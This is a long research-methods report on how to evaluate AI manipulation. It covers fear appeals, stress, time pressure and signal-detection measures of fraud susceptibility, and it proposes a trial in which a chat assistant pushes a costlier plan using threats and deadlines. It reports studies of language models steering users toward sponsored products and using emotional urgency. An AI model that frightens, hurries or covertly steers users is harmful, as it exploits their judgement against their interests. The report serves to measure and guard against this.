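A frightening message in a trial needs a remedy that participants believe in. Otherwise, a failure to persuade could mean either that fear doesn't work or that the advice seemed pointless. If the remedy is a one-off action that takes a few seconds, such as moving a study bonus between accounts, practical difficulties won't hide an effect. The comparison message should recommend the same action, give the same reasons to think it will work, and make it equally easy to do.

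The two versions should also contain the same facts and be about the same length. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 0.3 points per extra claim, so a frightening version with five more claims than its comparison might gain 1.5 points from those claims rather than from fear.

Evaluators can often change the emotional force of a sentence without changing its content. A neutral version might read, "In a bad year this fund could lose a quarter of its value, which on £40,000 would be £10,000." A frightening one could be, "In a bad year you could watch £10,000 of your £40,000 vanish, a quarter of everything in this fund." Both are 19 words long and give the same figures. Making a risk personal can also increase fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues describe a breast cancer leaflet that gave two groups the same statistic but told only one group, in effect, that the risk applied to them too.

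This kind of matching excludes the invented catastrophes that worry evaluators most. A message about a fictitious collapse frightens people partly by giving them false information, so any comparison message that made the same claims would also be deceptive. An evaluator could test the false warning as a separate condition and treat its effect as the combined result of fear and misinformation. Comparing it with a calm version of the same false claim would show how much the frightening language added.

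An exciting version of the message would also be useful. In the experiment by Kircanski and colleagues, excitement raised intention to buy as much as the negative state did. If a message about huge gains moved as many people as a message about ruin, that would be evidence that arousal matters, but not that fear has an effect beyond arousal.

Matching is harder in a live conversation because the model writes something different for each person. An evaluator can insert a fixed passage at the same point in every conversation, which gives good control but may sound unnatural, or let the model write freely and record the number of claims and words. But adjusting for those counts can introduce the same selection problem as keeping only responders, because the counts depend partly on how the participant reacted. The fixed passage is the better choice for a first test of fear.

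### Measuring felt fear

A short set of questions is usually the most practical measure. Participants might rate from 0 to 10 how afraid, worried and tense they feel at that moment, and also how angry, guilty and excited. The additional emotions make the purpose of the questions less obvious and help show whether the message caused fear specifically, which a single arousal rating can't show.

| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
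|---|---|---|
| Fear questions | Whether people say they are afraid | People may not notice or admit fear |
| Pleasantness and arousal ratings | Whether people feel bad, activated or both | Fear and anger can look identical |
| Skin conductance | Bodily arousal over several seconds, through changes in sweating | Excitement and surprise also raise it |
| Heart rate | Changes in the body during a message or decision | It can rise or fall, and movement affects it |

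Skin conductance is the better bodily measure for finding which part of a conversation aroused someone, because it can detect a reaction without interrupting the participant. However, typing disturbs the signal if the sensors are on the typing hand. Heart rate is easier to collect at home with a watch, but an alarming message may briefly slow the heart as the person pays attention, so someone whose heart rate doesn't rise isn't necessarily calm. Neither measure can identify fear by itself, so it is sensible to ask everyone about fear and measure skin conductance in a smaller laboratory group.

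Evaluators should measure beliefs about the danger separately from fear, because feelings and beliefs may change by different amounts. In *When information security depends on font size*, more prominent and threatening security warnings raised reported fear and intention to act, but had no significant effect on how vulnerable people thought they were. The paper gives a p-value of 0.57 for vulnerability, but the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.06, just above the usual threshold for significance. The study is therefore weak evidence that warnings can frighten people without changing their estimate of the risk.

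The same study shows why evaluators should check their questions. Its fear items had an internal consistency of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1, meaning that people who scored high on one item tended to score high on the others. The severity items scored 0.59, and the researchers dropped them. But high consistency doesn't show that the items measure fear, because people could answer three questions about "fear" consistently while thinking about annoyance.

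#### When asking about fear changes it

Asking people about fear can change both how afraid they feel and what they decide. Naming the feeling may calm someone, or make them realise that the chatbot is trying to scare them. The question may also make a mildly worried person more worried. The risk of these effects is greatest when the evaluator asks between the message and the decision, especially if the questions mention only fear.

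Asking people about their fear after they decide avoids influencing the decision but measures the fear less accurately. The woman with the savings might be terrified while deciding, then feel relieved once she has transferred her money and report little fear.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.30 in studies that measured felt fear and 0.28 in studies that didn't. This suggests, indirectly, that asking people about their fear doesn't greatly change how persuasive a message is. But the estimates are uncertain enough that the true difference could be about 0.15 in either direction, which is half the effect. The studies also differed in other ways, and the comparison can't show whether the questions changed the fear itself.

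An evaluator can measure how asking about fear affects decisions by randomly assigning participants to answer the fear questions before deciding, after deciding or not at all. If people who answer beforehand decide differently from those who are never asked, the questions have influenced their decisions. The evaluator can still use the answers given beforehand to check whether the message caused fear, but should estimate the message's effect on decisions from the other two groups.

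The evaluator also needs a baseline rating to account for fear that people already felt. Asking for it at the start could draw attention to the study's purpose, so the evaluator might collect it a day earlier, among questions about other moods. If even that seems too intrusive, one group of participants can read the messages and rate their fear, while a separate group from the same population makes the decisions. The evaluator then learns whether the messages frighten people like those in the trial, but not which individuals were afraid when they decided.

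## Varying stress and time pressure

People who are frightened or hurried are often also under stress. To test how a chatbot affects people in that state, an evaluator could stress participants before the conversation or limit their time to decide. Psychologists and economists have tried both, mostly without AI. Their results give evaluators good reason to vary how much time participants have, but little reason to stress them.

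### How acute stress works

Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and mental response to a demand that feels threatening or hard to meet. The sympathetic nervous system responds at once by releasing adrenaline and noradrenaline, which speed up the heart. A slower chain of signals from the brain causes the adrenal glands to release the hormone cortisol. Mulay, Doehring and colleagues (2025), in *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, put the cortisol peak at about 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins.

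The standard way to cause acute stress in a laboratory is the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview that Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch (2015) describe in *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*. Participants get three minutes to prepare, then spend five minutes arguing that they are the best candidate for their dream job. They then spend another five minutes counting down from a number such as 2,023 in steps of 17. Two or three people in white coats watch without reacting, and a camera records everything. About 70 to 80 per cent of participants release two to three times as much cortisol as in a calm control condition. The placebo version involves similar mental work without the judgement, as participants talk aloud about a film or a holiday and do simple addition with nobody watching.

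A cold-water test is quicker to run than the mock interview. *Does acute stress influence the Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer effect?* used a filmed version, in which participants held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while a camera recorded their faces. The control group used lukewarm water and had no camera. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) report in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* that cold water without an audience causes a weaker cortisol response than the mock interview.

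The delay between the stress and the decision matters because adrenaline rises and falls faster than cortisol. Five minutes after the ice water, adrenaline is high and cortisol is still rising. Half an hour later, cortisol is near its peak and the adrenaline response has largely passed. Two studies that use the same stressor can therefore test people in different bodily states.

It is also safer for a manipulation check to ask participants how stressed they feel, in addition to measuring cortisol in their saliva. *Coping with Stress in Athletes* cites a review of studies that used the Trier test, only about a quarter of which found a significant correlation between people's cortisol response and how stressed they felt. An evaluator who measured only cortisol could therefore describe participants as stressed when they felt fine.

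### What stress does to decisions

There is good reason to expect stress to make people easier to manipulate. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that stress impaired working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking. The woman with £40,000 would need both abilities to compare the chatbot's warning with what she already knows about her fund. But people who do worse on a memory test don't necessarily make worse decisions, and research on how stress affects decisions is much less consistent.

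The psychologists Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 studies of decisions under stress, with 1,829 participants. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues, 2022) summarises their results. Stress increased risk taking by 0.26 standard deviations in tasks where taking risks was a losing strategy, but by only 0.01 in other tasks. Stressors such as a mock interview had a significant effect of 0.19, while physical stressors such as cold water had a non-significant effect of 0.09.

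The figure of 0.26 is the most relevant to manipulation, because a manipulative chatbot also steers people towards bad bets. The effect is small and would put the average stressed person above about 60 per cent of unstressed people in risk taking. The tasks also differ from taking advice. In the Iowa Gambling Task, for example, players draw cards from four decks and must learn that the two decks with the biggest wins lose money in the long run. Stress could raise their losses by slowing this learning, which has no obvious counterpart in a single conversation about savings.

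#### Stress and impatience

Stress might also make people prefer whatever they can have immediately, which would help a chatbot that urges them to act now. Researchers test this with delay discounting, the degree to which a reward loses value because someone has to wait for it. They offer a series of choices such as €20 today or €40 in a month, and fit a curve to the answers:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the amount, D is the delay, V is what the delayed amount is worth to the person today, and k measures impatience. If k is 0.03 per day, €40 in 30 days is worth 40 / 1.9, or about €21, so the person waits. If k is 0.04, it is worth 40 / 2.2, or about €18, and the person takes the €20.

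Forbes and colleagues pooled 14 effects from 11 experiments, with 1,097 participants, in which researchers deliberately stressed people before they chose between immediate and delayed rewards. On average, stress shifted choices towards the immediate reward by 0.18 standard deviations, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.57 towards impatience to 0.20 towards patience, which is wide enough to include a moderate effect. Much of that width came from one unusual study. Without it, the average shift was 0.03 and the interval ran from 0.17 towards impatience to 0.11 towards patience, so any typical effect is probably small.

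An earlier meta-analysis, from 2014, found a moderate to large link between stress and impatience. Most of its studies didn't cause stress experimentally, and some used questionnaires about how stressful people's lives were. Impatient people may end up with more stressful lives, and low income could contribute to both impatience and stress.

Forbes and colleagues also found no experiments in which the stress and the decision had the same source. In all 11 experiments they reviewed, the stress came from a speech or a cold hand, and people then chose between sums of money. The advertising experiment by Kircanski and colleagues had the same limitation. Stress about the decision itself could have a different effect.

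#### Conflicting results on risk

Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, put 194 people through either a group version of the Trier test or a calm alternative, then asked them to choose between pairs of gambles. They had preregistered the prediction that stress would increase risk taking, but found no significant effect. Of the 16 similar earlier studies they summarize, five found no effect, five found more risk taking in at least some participants or conditions, three found less, and three found that the direction depended on the person, the gamble or the timing.

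Sex may explain some of the disagreement. *Acute Stress Increases Sex Differences in Risk Seeking* (Lighthall, Mather and Gorlick, 2009) found that stress increased risk taking in men and reduced it in women. Starcke and Brand found no significant difference between the sexes across all their studies, although the difference was nearly significant for stressors such as the mock interview (p = 0.051).

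Timing is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it also conflicts. In one of the 16 studies, 40 people were more cautious 5 and 18 minutes after the stress and took more risks after 28 minutes. Mulay and colleagues likewise found slightly fewer risky choices straight after stress, 37.1 per cent compared with 40.9 per cent. But in another of the 16 studies, which had 352 participants, stress increased risk taking only when people chose directly afterwards.

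Parslow and Rose suggest that some of these effects may be errors, and that only two of the 16 studies took this possibility into account. Suppose two people each see ten pairs of gambles, and both prefer the safer gamble in three of them. One always picks the gamble they prefer, so they make three safe choices. The other is flustered and picks the wrong gamble a fifth of the time, so they make 3.8 safe choices on average. The flustered person looks more cautious but has the same preferences.

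Errors could mislead an evaluator in the same way. If 10 per cent of calm participants would follow a chatbot's bad advice, and stress makes people pick the option they didn't intend a fifth of the time, 26 per cent of stressed participants will follow it, even though the message is no more persuasive. A trial can detect this by including a few choices with an obviously better option, such as £2 rather than £1 for no extra effort, and checking whether stressed people get more of them wrong.

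Some researchers have looked for the effect in subgroups of participants. Dreyer and colleagues stressed 40 students and compared them with 40 others. They also divided the stressed group by cortisol response and found that students whose cortisol rose a little made riskier choices than those whose cortisol rose a lot. The researchers did not randomly assign the size of the rise, so this comparison has the same weakness as Kircanski and colleagues' analysis of "responders".

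Raising the hormones directly avoids this problem. Fricke, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Risky decision-making in the balloon analogue risk task*, randomly assigned 96 people to receive a drug that raises cortisol, one that raises noradrenaline activity, both or neither. The drugs worked as intended but had no substantial effect on how far people would inflate a virtual balloon that paid more as it grew and nothing if it burst. Participants' moods didn't change either, so the experiment can't rule out an effect that depends on feeling stressed.

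#### Stress and other people's information

For persuasion evaluations, how people gamble under stress matters less than whether they give more weight to what others tell them. *Social learning under acute stress* (Cingl, 2018) tested this with 140 people, who judged probabilities from their own evidence and other people's choices. Cingl expected stress to make them rely more on others, but it had no detectable effect on this.

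In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, researchers gave people mostly alarming articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and modelled how far their concern moved:

change in concern = α × (message − initial concern)

All the quantities run from 0 to 1. The articles scored 0.81 because 81 per cent of their positive and negative statements were negative, and α is the share of the distance between the reader's starting point and that score that the reader moves. In the unstressed group, α was 0.43, so someone who began at 0.40 would move 0.43 × 0.41, or about 0.18, and end at 0.58. The researchers concluded that stress reduced the influence of such information. Reading articles about a household chemical is very different from being told that you are about to lose your savings, but the result is a reason not to assume that stress makes people more receptive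 to frightening messages.

#### Stressful lives and fraud

Surveys seem to show a stronger connection. *A MOMENT'S NOTICE* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey by AARP, an American organisation for older people, which screened over 9,000 adults and questioned 3,280 of them in detail. The 1,085 who had lost money to a scam reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 among the others.

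The survey can't show that stress made people vulnerable. Losing money to a scam can itself cause debt, arguments and illness, so some of the events may have been consequences of the fraud. Someone still upset about the loss may also remember more of the year's troubles. Victims had encountered 58 per cent more scams than the other group, which gave them more chances to lose money. They also had less family support, which may leave people with more problems and nobody to consult about a suspicious call.

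Even if stressful events caused some of the losses, the survey would be weak evidence about the effects of acute stress. A divorce can last for months and may make someone lonely, poor or short of sleep, and an evaluator can't reproduce those conditions by having participants hold a hand in ice water. The survey is more useful for deciding whom to recruit. If people going through a difficult year are more vulnerable, a trial that screens them out will underestimate the harm.

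### Whether to stress participants

An evaluator generally does not need a laboratory stressor, such as a mock interview. Any stress an alarming message causes is part of its effect, so comparing people randomly assigned to an alarming or calm version already includes it. Adding a mock interview would instead test whether people already stressed by something else are easier to persuade.

That question matters, but answering it this way would take a large study. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, a researcher needs about 460 people split between two groups, and for an effect of 0.19, about 870. Testing whether stress strengthens a message's effect means comparing two differences, which takes about four times as many people for an effect of the same size, or about 3,500 for the smaller effect. The group version of the Trier test handles up to six people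 at a time, so that many participants would need nearly 600 sessions. The procedure is also designed to upset people, so an ethics committee would want a strong reason to allow it.

An easier approach is to ask all participants how stressed they are before the conversation and check whether the alarming version affects the more stressed participants more strongly. The evaluator wouldn't learn whether stress itself caused the difference, because stressed people may also be poorer or lonelier. But a developer deciding whom to protect mainly needs to know which users are most affected, and this comparison would help identify them.

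A laboratory stressor makes sense for a researcher who specifically wants to know whether stress makes people vulnerable to AI persuasion. When *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* reviewed the research in 2020, nobody had tested the direct effects of acute stress on online social engineering, meaning attacks that trick people rather than break into computers. An experiment with a laboratory stressor would need to use the placebo version of the interview as its control and measure decisions both soon after the stress and half an hour later.

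### Varying the time to decide

Time limits are cheaper and usually less unpleasant than inducing stress, and they are more relevant to a chatbot that tells someone to hurry. An evaluator can enforce a real limit or have the model use an urgency cue, though people may not believe the cue.

Most experiments that impose a real time limit ask people to tell fraudulent messages from genuine ones. Counting the scams people catch can be misleading, because someone who distrusts every message will catch them all. Researchers therefore use signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people distinguish the two kinds of message and how readily they call a message fraudulent.

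#### Discrimination and willingness to accept

Suppose participants with no time limit see a mix of scams and genuine offers and flag the ones they think are scams. They flag 80 per cent of the scams (their hit rate) and 20 per cent of the genuine offers (their false alarm rate).

The theory assumes that every offer strikes a person as more or less suspicious. How suspicious genuine offers seem follows one bell curve, and how suspicious scams seem follows another, which overlaps the first but is centred higher. The person flags any offer that seems more suspicious than some threshold. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and a larger d′ means that the person tells scams from genuine offers more accurately. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres is called c, and a positive c means that the person leans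 towards accepting offers.

To calculate them, we convert each rate to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. The z-score is 0 for a rate of 50 per cent, 0.84 for 80 per cent and −0.84 for 20 per cent.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] = −½ × [0.84 + (−0.84)] = 0

Suppose the evaluator hurries people and gets one of two results. The last row of the table shows people who took their time but had just read a warning about fraud.

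| Invented group | Scams flagged | Genuine offers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Hurried, less accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Hurried, more accepting | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| Unhurried, warned about fraud | 90% | 35% | 1.67 | −0.45 |

In the less accurate group, hurrying has made scams and genuine offers harder to tell apart. The more accepting group can tell them apart as well as unhurried people can, but it accepts more of both. The warned group has become more suspicious of both but no better at telling them apart.

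If the evaluator had shown people only scams, the results would be 80, 70, 65 and 90 per cent. The more accepting group would seem to have the worst judgement of the four, and the warning would seem to have improved people's judgement. Only the responses to genuine offers show that both conclusions are wrong. An experiment by Yan and Gozu has this weakness because every email in it was a phishing email, meaning one that tries to trick the reader into giving away money or information. People who had to read the emails carefully identified more of them as fraudulent than people who answered at first glance, but careful reading may have improved their judgement or just made them more suspicious.

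A change in c can still do more damage than a change in d′. Out of 1,000 offers that include 100 scams, the unhurried group accepts 20 scams, the less accurate group 30 and the more accepting group 35. But the more accepting group turns down only 90 of the 900 genuine offers, while the less accurate group turns down 270. Which group is worse off depends on how much harm accepting a scam does compared with turning down a genuine offer.

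The two changes also have different implications for manipulation. A fall in d′ is fairly direct evidence that hurrying weakened people's ability to reason. A rise in c may be a sensible response to a real deadline, since someone who waits could lose a good offer. But if the chatbot invented the deadline, it has tricked people into being less cautious, and they may lose money even though their judgement is no worse.

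To measure both, an AI evaluation has to include good advice as well as bad. In a version of the savings conversation, the model would recommend a suitable fund to half the participants and an unsuitable one to the rest. Some participants in each half would also be given the false deadline. Each person makes only one decision, so the evaluator would calculate d′ and c from each group's acceptance rates. If the deadline raises acceptance of both funds, it has made people more willing to accept recommendations in general. If acceptance of the unsuitable fund rises while acceptance of the suitable one stays the same or falls, people have become worse at telling the funds apart.

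#### Experiments with enforced limits

Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 students and university staff to judge 18 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones. They randomly assigned participants either to take their time, which usually meant 10 to 15 minutes, or to judge the whole set in five minutes, about eight seconds per email. They offered a prize draw for the three most accurate participants as an incentive.

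The hurried group had an average d′ of 1.00, compared with 1.19 for the others. Someone with c at 0 would judge about 69 per cent of the emails correctly at the lower value and 72 per cent at the higher, a difference of roughly one mistake in 36 emails. Cutting the time by at least half therefore reduced accuracy, but only slightly. The participants were mostly about 19 and knew that they were looking for fraud, whereas someone reading email at work is usually thinking about something else.

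The published comparison doesn't include c. Across both groups, people flagged 67 per cent of the phishing emails and about 31 per cent of the genuine ones, which gives an overall c close to 0. The hurried group could still have been slightly more accepting and the other group slightly more suspicious. Jones and colleagues have made their raw data public, so another researcher could check this.

Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, found a larger effect, but only for one kind of scam. They showed 16 situations, half of them fraudulent, to 170 people in China. Some situations promised a gain, and others threatened a loss. One group had no time limit. The other had a limit for each item, set at the first group's average time and rounded up (40 seconds for an item that averaged 36). The hurried group reported feeling more time pressure,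 so the limits had some effect even though they were fairly generous.

Average discrimination (d′) was 1.70 in the hurried group and 2.49 in the unhurried one. These figures appear to be sums over the two kinds of fraud, which would make the averages for each kind 0.85 and 1.25. Time pressure significantly reduced discrimination for threatened losses but not for promised gains. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people quickly recognize an offer that is too good to be true but need longer to find what is wrong with a message about a frozen account.

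If this is right, a false deadline should do the most harm alongside a frightening message, which is the combination that the alarming chatbot uses. However, several features of the experiment weaken that conclusion:

- The researchers needed the unhurried group's times to set the limits, so they must have tested at least some of that group first. The paper doesn't mention random assignment. The groups had similar scores for trust, thinking style and appetite for risk, but could have differed in other ways.
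- The instructions told the hurried group that missing answers could affect their pay. Some of the effect may come from worry about money rather than lack of time.
- Each person judged only four items of each type, so a single changed answer moves a rate by 25 percentage points. If someone flags all four scams, the z-score is infinite and the researcher has to adjust it.
- The paper doesn't report c, so "susceptibility" here means poor discrimination. Some of the hurried group's mistakes may have been rejections of genuine messages, which wouldn't cost them money to a fraudster.

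Together, the two experiments make it likely that a real time limit reduces people's ability to spot fraud, at least slightly. Neither tested political claims or false news. These often have no suspicious link or sender's address to notice, so extra time might help people less, or help only those who use it to look something up.

Very tight limits can also cause stress. Mulay and colleagues induced stress by giving participants arithmetic problems with a time limit that was always shorter than the person's average response time, and by showing them how badly they were doing. Participants rated their stress at 7.6 out of 10, compared with 4.1 for easier problems with more time. An evaluator who enforces a very tight limit should therefore ask people how stressed they feel as well as how hurried, because either could explain a worse decision.

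#### Claims of urgency

There is less evidence about urgency cues than about actual time limits. Fraudsters do use these cues. Lyu and colleagues cite research in which phishing emails often relied on words such as "warning" and "deadline", and an analysis that found fear-inducing content in more than 60 per cent of the phishing emails it examined. The popularity of a tactic is weak evidence that it is effective, because fraudsters copy one another as well as keeping what works.

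Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, interviewed 71 victims in China, many of whom described a similar sequence. The fraudster first established a believable identity, such as a police officer or a customer service agent, then used urgency, threats or promised rewards to heighten the victim's emotions. One caller claimed a victim's bank card had been used for money laundering. These accounts are useful for writing realistic test messages, but they can't show that urgency caused the losses. Every interviewee had been a victim, so the study could not compare them with people who heard the same urgent story and hung up. Someone who has lost money may also decide in hindsight that they were rushed.

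Lyu and colleagues briefly describe the most relevant experiment, by Wang and colleagues, in which students were more likely to respond to fraudulent messages that stated a time limit. This suggests that urgency cues can work, but the time limit could have made students either worse at recognising fraud or readier to answer anything with a deadline.

*Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2025) offers a theory of why urgency might work. In this theory, people first respond to a message intuitively and analyse it only if they notice that something doesn't fit. Under urgent conditions they may miss the inconsistency and so never analyse the message. The theory fits the experiments with real time limits, but the paper presents no new data.

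An urgency cue has this effect only if it makes people spend less time thinking or checking, and if spending less time makes their decisions worse. Experiments with enforced time limits test only the second step. The chatbot's midnight deadline might not hurry the woman if she doesn't believe it, or if she recognises it as a sales tactic and becomes more suspicious. It could also influence her without hurrying her, because a fund that closes at midnight sounds popular.

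An evaluator can find out which of these happened by recording how long people take to decide and whether they look anything up, then asking if they felt hurried and believed the deadline. If the false deadline changes decisions but not the time people take, results from experiments with enforced time limits probably don't explain its effect, but those results become much more relevant if it makes people decide in half the time.

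## Designing a trial that separates fear, urgency and argument

A trial that puts fear and urgency into the same message can't show which one changed anyone's decision. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people AI-written advice. One condition, called "emotional urgency", used scarcity, fear or time pressure. People in this condition averaged 0.53 on an index of vulnerability, compared with 0.22 for neutral advice. The index combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction, so a message could raise it just by upsetting people who then ignored the advice. An evaluator can avoid both problems by varying fear and urgency separately and making a real choice the main outcome.

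What follows is a proposed design for such a trial, which nobody has yet run.

### Four messages and a control

Participants earn a £2 bonus and learn that a random draw will take £1 of it from one person in five. They must choose one of two invented protection plans and pay for it from the bonus. Plan A costs 20p and Plan B 50p. Both repay the lost £1 in full, so participants finish with £1.80 under Plan A and £1.50 under Plan B, whatever happens in the draw. Plan B also sends an instant confirmation, which gives a chat assistant something to recommend but doesn't affect anyone's payment. Everyone reads a short description of both plans, including the prices, before the assistant appears.

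The assistant then recommends Plan B. The evaluator writes its messages in advance and randomly assigns each participant to one of four versions. The confirmation feature and the recommendation itself have the same wording in all four, and only these sentences differ:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | One participant in every five loses £1 of the bonus. Plan B repays it in full. You have no time limit for choosing a plan. | One participant in every five loses £1 of the bonus. Plan B repays it in full. You have 60 seconds left to choose a plan. |
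| Threat | You could be the one in five watching £1 vanish. Plan B repays it in full. You have no time limit for choosing a plan. | You could be the one in five watching £1 vanish. Plan B repays it in full. You have 60 seconds left to choose a plan. |

This is a factorial trial, in which researchers randomise each person on two or more factors at once, here threat and deadline. Every version is 25 words long and gives the same odds, loss and repayment. The deadline is also true, because the software gives Plan A to anyone who hasn't chosen after 60 seconds. The evaluator counts these people as not choosing Plan B and reports how many there were.

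An enforced deadline combines an urgency cue with real time pressure. To test the cue alone, the evaluator would need two more cells in which the assistant states a deadline and nothing happens when it passes. The assistant would then be lying to participants, so it makes sense to try the honest deadline first.

A fifth group reads the two descriptions and chooses without any contact with the assistant, which shows how often people pick Plan B unprompted. The difference between this group and the calm, unhurried group is the effect of the recommendation and its argument. Differences among the four assistant groups show what fear and urgency add. The control text should be plain, unlike some of the cards that Akbulut and colleagues used, which already contained alarming claims.

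Participants have to choose immediately after the message. In the advertising experiment by Kircanski and colleagues, the emotional effect of the game weakened during the task, which took about 35 minutes in all. Excited participants' scores for positive arousal rose by 0.69 in the first half, but by the second half they were slightly below their starting level. The effect of a single frightening sentence will probably wear off faster.

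Losing £1 isn't very frightening, which is the obvious weakness of this design. The evaluator would need a pilot in which participants rate their fear, to find out whether the threat worries them at all. If the trial found an effect, it would show that slight pressure can worsen a small decision, but we would learn little about the woman with £40,000 if it found none.

### What a tactic does and what a model can do

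The four fixed messages test the effect of each tactic. A developer also wants to know what its model can do when it chooses its own words, which requires two more groups. In both, the model tries to get the participant to choose Plan B in a free conversation of up to five exchanges. The system prompt lets the model frighten and hurry people in one group and forbids both in the other. Neither prompt allows false statements, so the model that may hurry people is also given a control that sets a real deadline.

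The trial needs both fixed messages and free conversations. Using only free conversations would bring back the confounding in Google DeepMind's correlations, because the model would select whom to threaten. Fixed messages avoid this, but they are written in advance, so they can't be timed to the conversation or tailored to a particular worry.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of testing persuasion in free conversation. The researchers had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue in which they had randomly marked one product in five as sponsored. When a chat assistant only listed the sponsored books first, 26.8 per cent of people chose one. When the researchers told the assistant to promote them, 61.2 per cent did. The 34-point gap is strong evidence of how much current models can influence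 choices when given that instruction.

However, the instruction changed many things at once. The models praised the sponsored books, tailored the pitch to the reader, and described the other books briefly or with caveats. Adding caveats to the other books had the strongest statistical link with success of these tactics. But the models chose when to use each tactic, so this link may be confounded too. A fixed-message trial could test whether the caveats caused the choices.

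The two parts of the proposed trial could easily give different results. If the fixed threat raises the share of participants choosing Plan B by 5 points but permission to use pressure adds nothing in free conversation, the model may rarely use pressure even when allowed to, or the model without permission may persuade just as well with better arguments. If permission adds 8 points and the fixed threat adds nothing, the model may have found a more effective way to frighten people, or it may have used guilt. Reading the transcripts would suggest which, and the evaluator could then write that tactic into a new set of fixed messages.

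The free conversations differ from the fixed messages in length, number of facts and much else, so comparing the two directly would not show what caused any gap in their results.

### Choosing the outcomes

The main outcome is whether someone chooses Plan B, which costs them 30p. The price gap needs a pilot too. Salvi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to keep their chosen book or take cash. When they offered $2 in a pilot, almost everyone took the money, which would have left little room to detect a difference. With $1, about 35 per cent kept the book. If hardly anyone in the pilot picks Plan B, the evaluator should reduce the 30p gap.

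Ratings of the assistant are a poor substitute for a costly choice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants who had discussed it with an AI rated the advice as more convincing than those who had discussed it with another person did, by 0.91 standard deviations, a large difference. Yet the two groups gave similar amounts. This doesn't show that AI can't change donations, because the AI wasn't trying to steer anyone, and when it suggested a donation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

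The second outcome is whether people check the plans before choosing. A button on the choice screen opens a comparison of the two plans with the final payments, and the software records who opens it before making a choice. The comparison should take about 20 seconds to read, so that hurried participants have time to use it. If the deadline makes people check less and choose Plan B more, it may have worked by discouraging them from checking. The evaluator could test this by randomly removing the button for some participants. If the explanation is right, the deadline should affect their choices much less. A threat might also make people check more, which would be a sensible response.

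After choosing, participants rate from 0 to 100 how good Plan B is for them. Most existing evaluations use this kind of stated belief as their outcome, so including it allows a direct comparison with them. Asking before the choice might make people stop and think, while asking afterwards lets them justify their choice. The latter problem is less serious here because the choice is the main outcome. The belief rating is most useful for finding cases in which pressure changes the choice but not the belief.

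To distinguish poorer judgement from a greater willingness to accept advice, the trial would need a signal detection analysis, and the assistant would have to recommend Plan A to some participants.

#### The same choice a day later

The next day, everyone receives a plain message with the two descriptions and no recommendation or deadline, and chooses again. The message explains that a coin toss will decide which of their two choices counts, so both choices involve real money. The evaluator shouldn't mention the second choice on the first day, because people who expect another chance may take less care.

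A reversal at this point is better evidence of manipulation than a change in belief. A good argument changes beliefs too, but its reasons are usually still convincing the next morning. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), for example, a chatbot corrected people's misconceptions about money, and the change was still detectable ten days later. A choice that depended on being frightened or hurried should weaken once the fear and the deadline have gone. The person is also judging the first decision by their own standards, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide what they ought to want.

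Some people change their minds for ordinary reasons, so the number of reversals means little without a comparison. These figures are invented:

| Out of 1,000 people | Calm, no deadline | Threat and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Plan B on the first day | 200 | 290 |
| Switched from B to A | 50 | 130 |
| Switched from A to B | 20 | 20 |
| Chose Plan B on the second day | 170 | 180 |

Pressure added 90 choices of Plan B on the first day, but only 10 remained on the second. The evaluator should calculate these differences from everyone in each group. Looking only at people who first chose Plan B would compare two different kinds of people, 290 in the pressure group and 200 in the other. This would bring back the selection problem that affected Kircanski and colleagues' analysis of "responders".

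The measure can still mislead in several ways:

- People like to be consistent. Someone who was pushed into Plan B may keep it to avoid admitting a mistake, and the trial would miss the manipulation.
- A false belief can outlast the fear. If the chatbot convinces the woman with the savings that her fund is collapsing, she may feel calm the next day and still want to move her money.
- Calm people aren't always right. Someone who buys flood insurance after an accurate warning and cancels it on a sunny day has reversed a good decision, and the measure would count the warning as manipulative.
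- The second question may itself suggest that something was wrong with the first choice. Giving every group the same message makes the comparison fair, but pressured people might still be quicker to take the hint.
- Some people won't come back, and the ones who felt pressured may be the likeliest to stay away. Paying the bonus after the second choice would help. The evaluator can treat missing people as having kept their first choice, then check whether the conclusion survives if they all switched.

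Participants in the proposed trial make their second choice before the debriefing. Salvi and colleagues instead let people reconsider after explaining the experiment and naming the sponsored books. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points among people whom the assistant had tried to persuade, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among people who had used an ordinary search page. This is useful evidence about how people react when they learn that someone has steered them, but it can't show what they would have done after simply calming down.

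Kircanski and colleagues recommend that consumers put off big purchases until the next day. Their experiment didn't test this advice, but the second choice would.

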